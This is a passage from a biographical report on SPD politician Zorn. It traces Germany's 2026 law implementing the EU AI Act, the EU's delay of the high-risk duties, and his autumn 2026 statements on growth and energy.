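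The coalition then changed the bill in committee. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), dated 10 June, lists the amendments. The government must review the arrangement of authorities within 18 months and again within three years. A joint committee of federal and state authorities is to help them apply the rules consistently, and the coordination centre can offer training and non-binding guidance on its own initiative. In an accompanying resolution, the coalition kept a "one-stop shop" as a goal, as far as Germany's federal system allows.

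The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted for the amended bill in committee, the Greens and the AfD voted against it, and The Left abstained. The Left doubted that the new market-surveillance chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur would be independent, because it believed the agency's leadership would also run the chamber.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it in July after an attempt to send it to mediation failed. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published it on 28 July. Bitkom, the main association of the digital industry, had welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) as good news for companies that develop or use AI, since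 they would finally know who was responsible for what.

### How far the law met Zorn's demands

In December 2023, Zorn and Marvi called for one strong authority that would pool expertise, and warned against scattering responsibility. The law meets the first demand better than the second. The Bundesnetzagentur has a clear lead and a pool of experts that other authorities can use, but by the AfD's count in the committee, six federal and 16 state authorities share the supervision. A start-up that sells one AI product to banks and another to schools may have to deal with BaFin and several state authorities. The advice centre can tell it whom to ask but cannot decide on those authorities' behalf. The review after 18 months and the goal of a one-stop shop suggest that the coalition was not sure the arrangement would work.

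In June 2023, Zorn had asked for a public register of AI in public administration. The law creates only a non-public register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. The Greens proposed a binding public overview of the AI that the federal administration uses, which was close to Zorn's demand. They also wanted to rule out biometric identification in public places, both in real time and afterwards. The SPD's committee members voted against the Greens' resolution, together with the CDU/CSU and the AfD.

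The SPD could have voted that way without changing its mind about either idea, because the resolution contained 21 points and coalition parties usually reject opposition motions together. But this law was an obvious opportunity to keep the two rapporteurs' February 2024 promise on biometric identification, and the coalition did not take it.

Zorn played no visible part in these stages of the bill. The SPD's speakers on 20 March were Schätzl, Matthias David Mieves and Wagner, the group's rapporteur. The committee's report attributes nothing to Zorn. As the deputy leader in charge of digital affairs, he may well have discussed the bill with the CDU/CSU in private, but crediting him with the amendments or blaming him for the missing register would be a guess.

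### The delay of the high-risk duties

While the Bundestag was working on the German law, the EU was changing the AI Act itself. The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to sensitive uses such as hiring, and the later one to AI that is part of regulated products. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

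The German government had pushed for changes. Wildberger told the Bundestag in March that it was actively involved in the negotiations and urgently wanted improvements. Sonja Lemke of The Left accused the government of using the delay to introduce high-risk systems, and gave the police software of the American company Palantir as an example. Wagner was more positive, saying the negotiations were moving in a better direction in some areas. She also supported a ban on pornographic AI tools used without the consent of the person shown.

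The technical standards, already a problem at the 2024 hearing, were still unfinished, which was a practical reason to wait. But job applicants must now wait another 16 months for the protection Zorn had wanted for them. Changing the deadline a few days before the duties were due to begin also did little for the legal certainty he had expected the Act to bring.

Zorn's view of the postponement is not documented, and it cannot be inferred from his party's support for parts of the amendment or the government's wish for a delay.

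### Growth, energy and digital sovereignty in autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026 Zorn commented in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Die Zeichen stehen auf Wachstum* (2026) on a new economic forecast. He said the economy was growing again and was much more robust than expected, despite turbulence in world trade and the war in the Persian Gulf. He called this a success for the coalition and credited it partly to the coalition's special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which allows the government to borrow €500 billion outside the normal budget.

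He wanted lower energy costs and more investment in future technologies. He told the coalition to concentrate on practical work in the coming weeks, much as he had advised the CDU/CSU during the tax dispute 14 months earlier. Government spending on this scale can raise growth, but he gave no figures to separate its effect from other causes. He also did not say how the coalition should make energy cheaper.

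The statement did not mention AI or digital sovereignty, although both were prominent in parliament that year. In July the Greens had argued in a motion on European AI, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), that new American export controls had cut foreign users off from Anthropic's latest models in June, and that Germany should not depend entirely on suppliers outside Europe. They asked the government to list the country's digital dependencies, set deadlines for reducing the critical ones and buy more European and open-source AI. They also wanted at least €100 billion for AI and related technology in the coming years. Zorn's call for investment in future technologies is compatible with the motion, but too general to count as a position on digital sovereignty.

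The Greens also requested a debate on AI regulation that September. Speakers from several groups thanked them for it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (25 September 2026). It is unclear whether Zorn was one of the speakers.

Bärbel Bas resigned as SPD leader and labour minister on 12 October, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Alexander Schweitzer soll Nachfolger von Bärbel Bas als Arbeitsminister werden* (2026). Laborenz (2026) also reported in *Personalwechsel in der SPD* that Alexander Schweitzer was due to take over the ministry. Bas's resignation did not in itself affect Zorn's post, because the parliamentary group elects its own deputy leaders.

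Later that month, Zorn criticised a possible run for the federal presidency by Ines Claus, who leads the CDU group in the Hessian state parliament. The news report, *SPD-Politiker Zorn sieht mögliche Claus-Kandidatur kritisch* (2026), described him as a member of the Bundestag from Hesse and did not mention the deputy leadership. He probably still holds the post, but there is no confirmation from November or early December.
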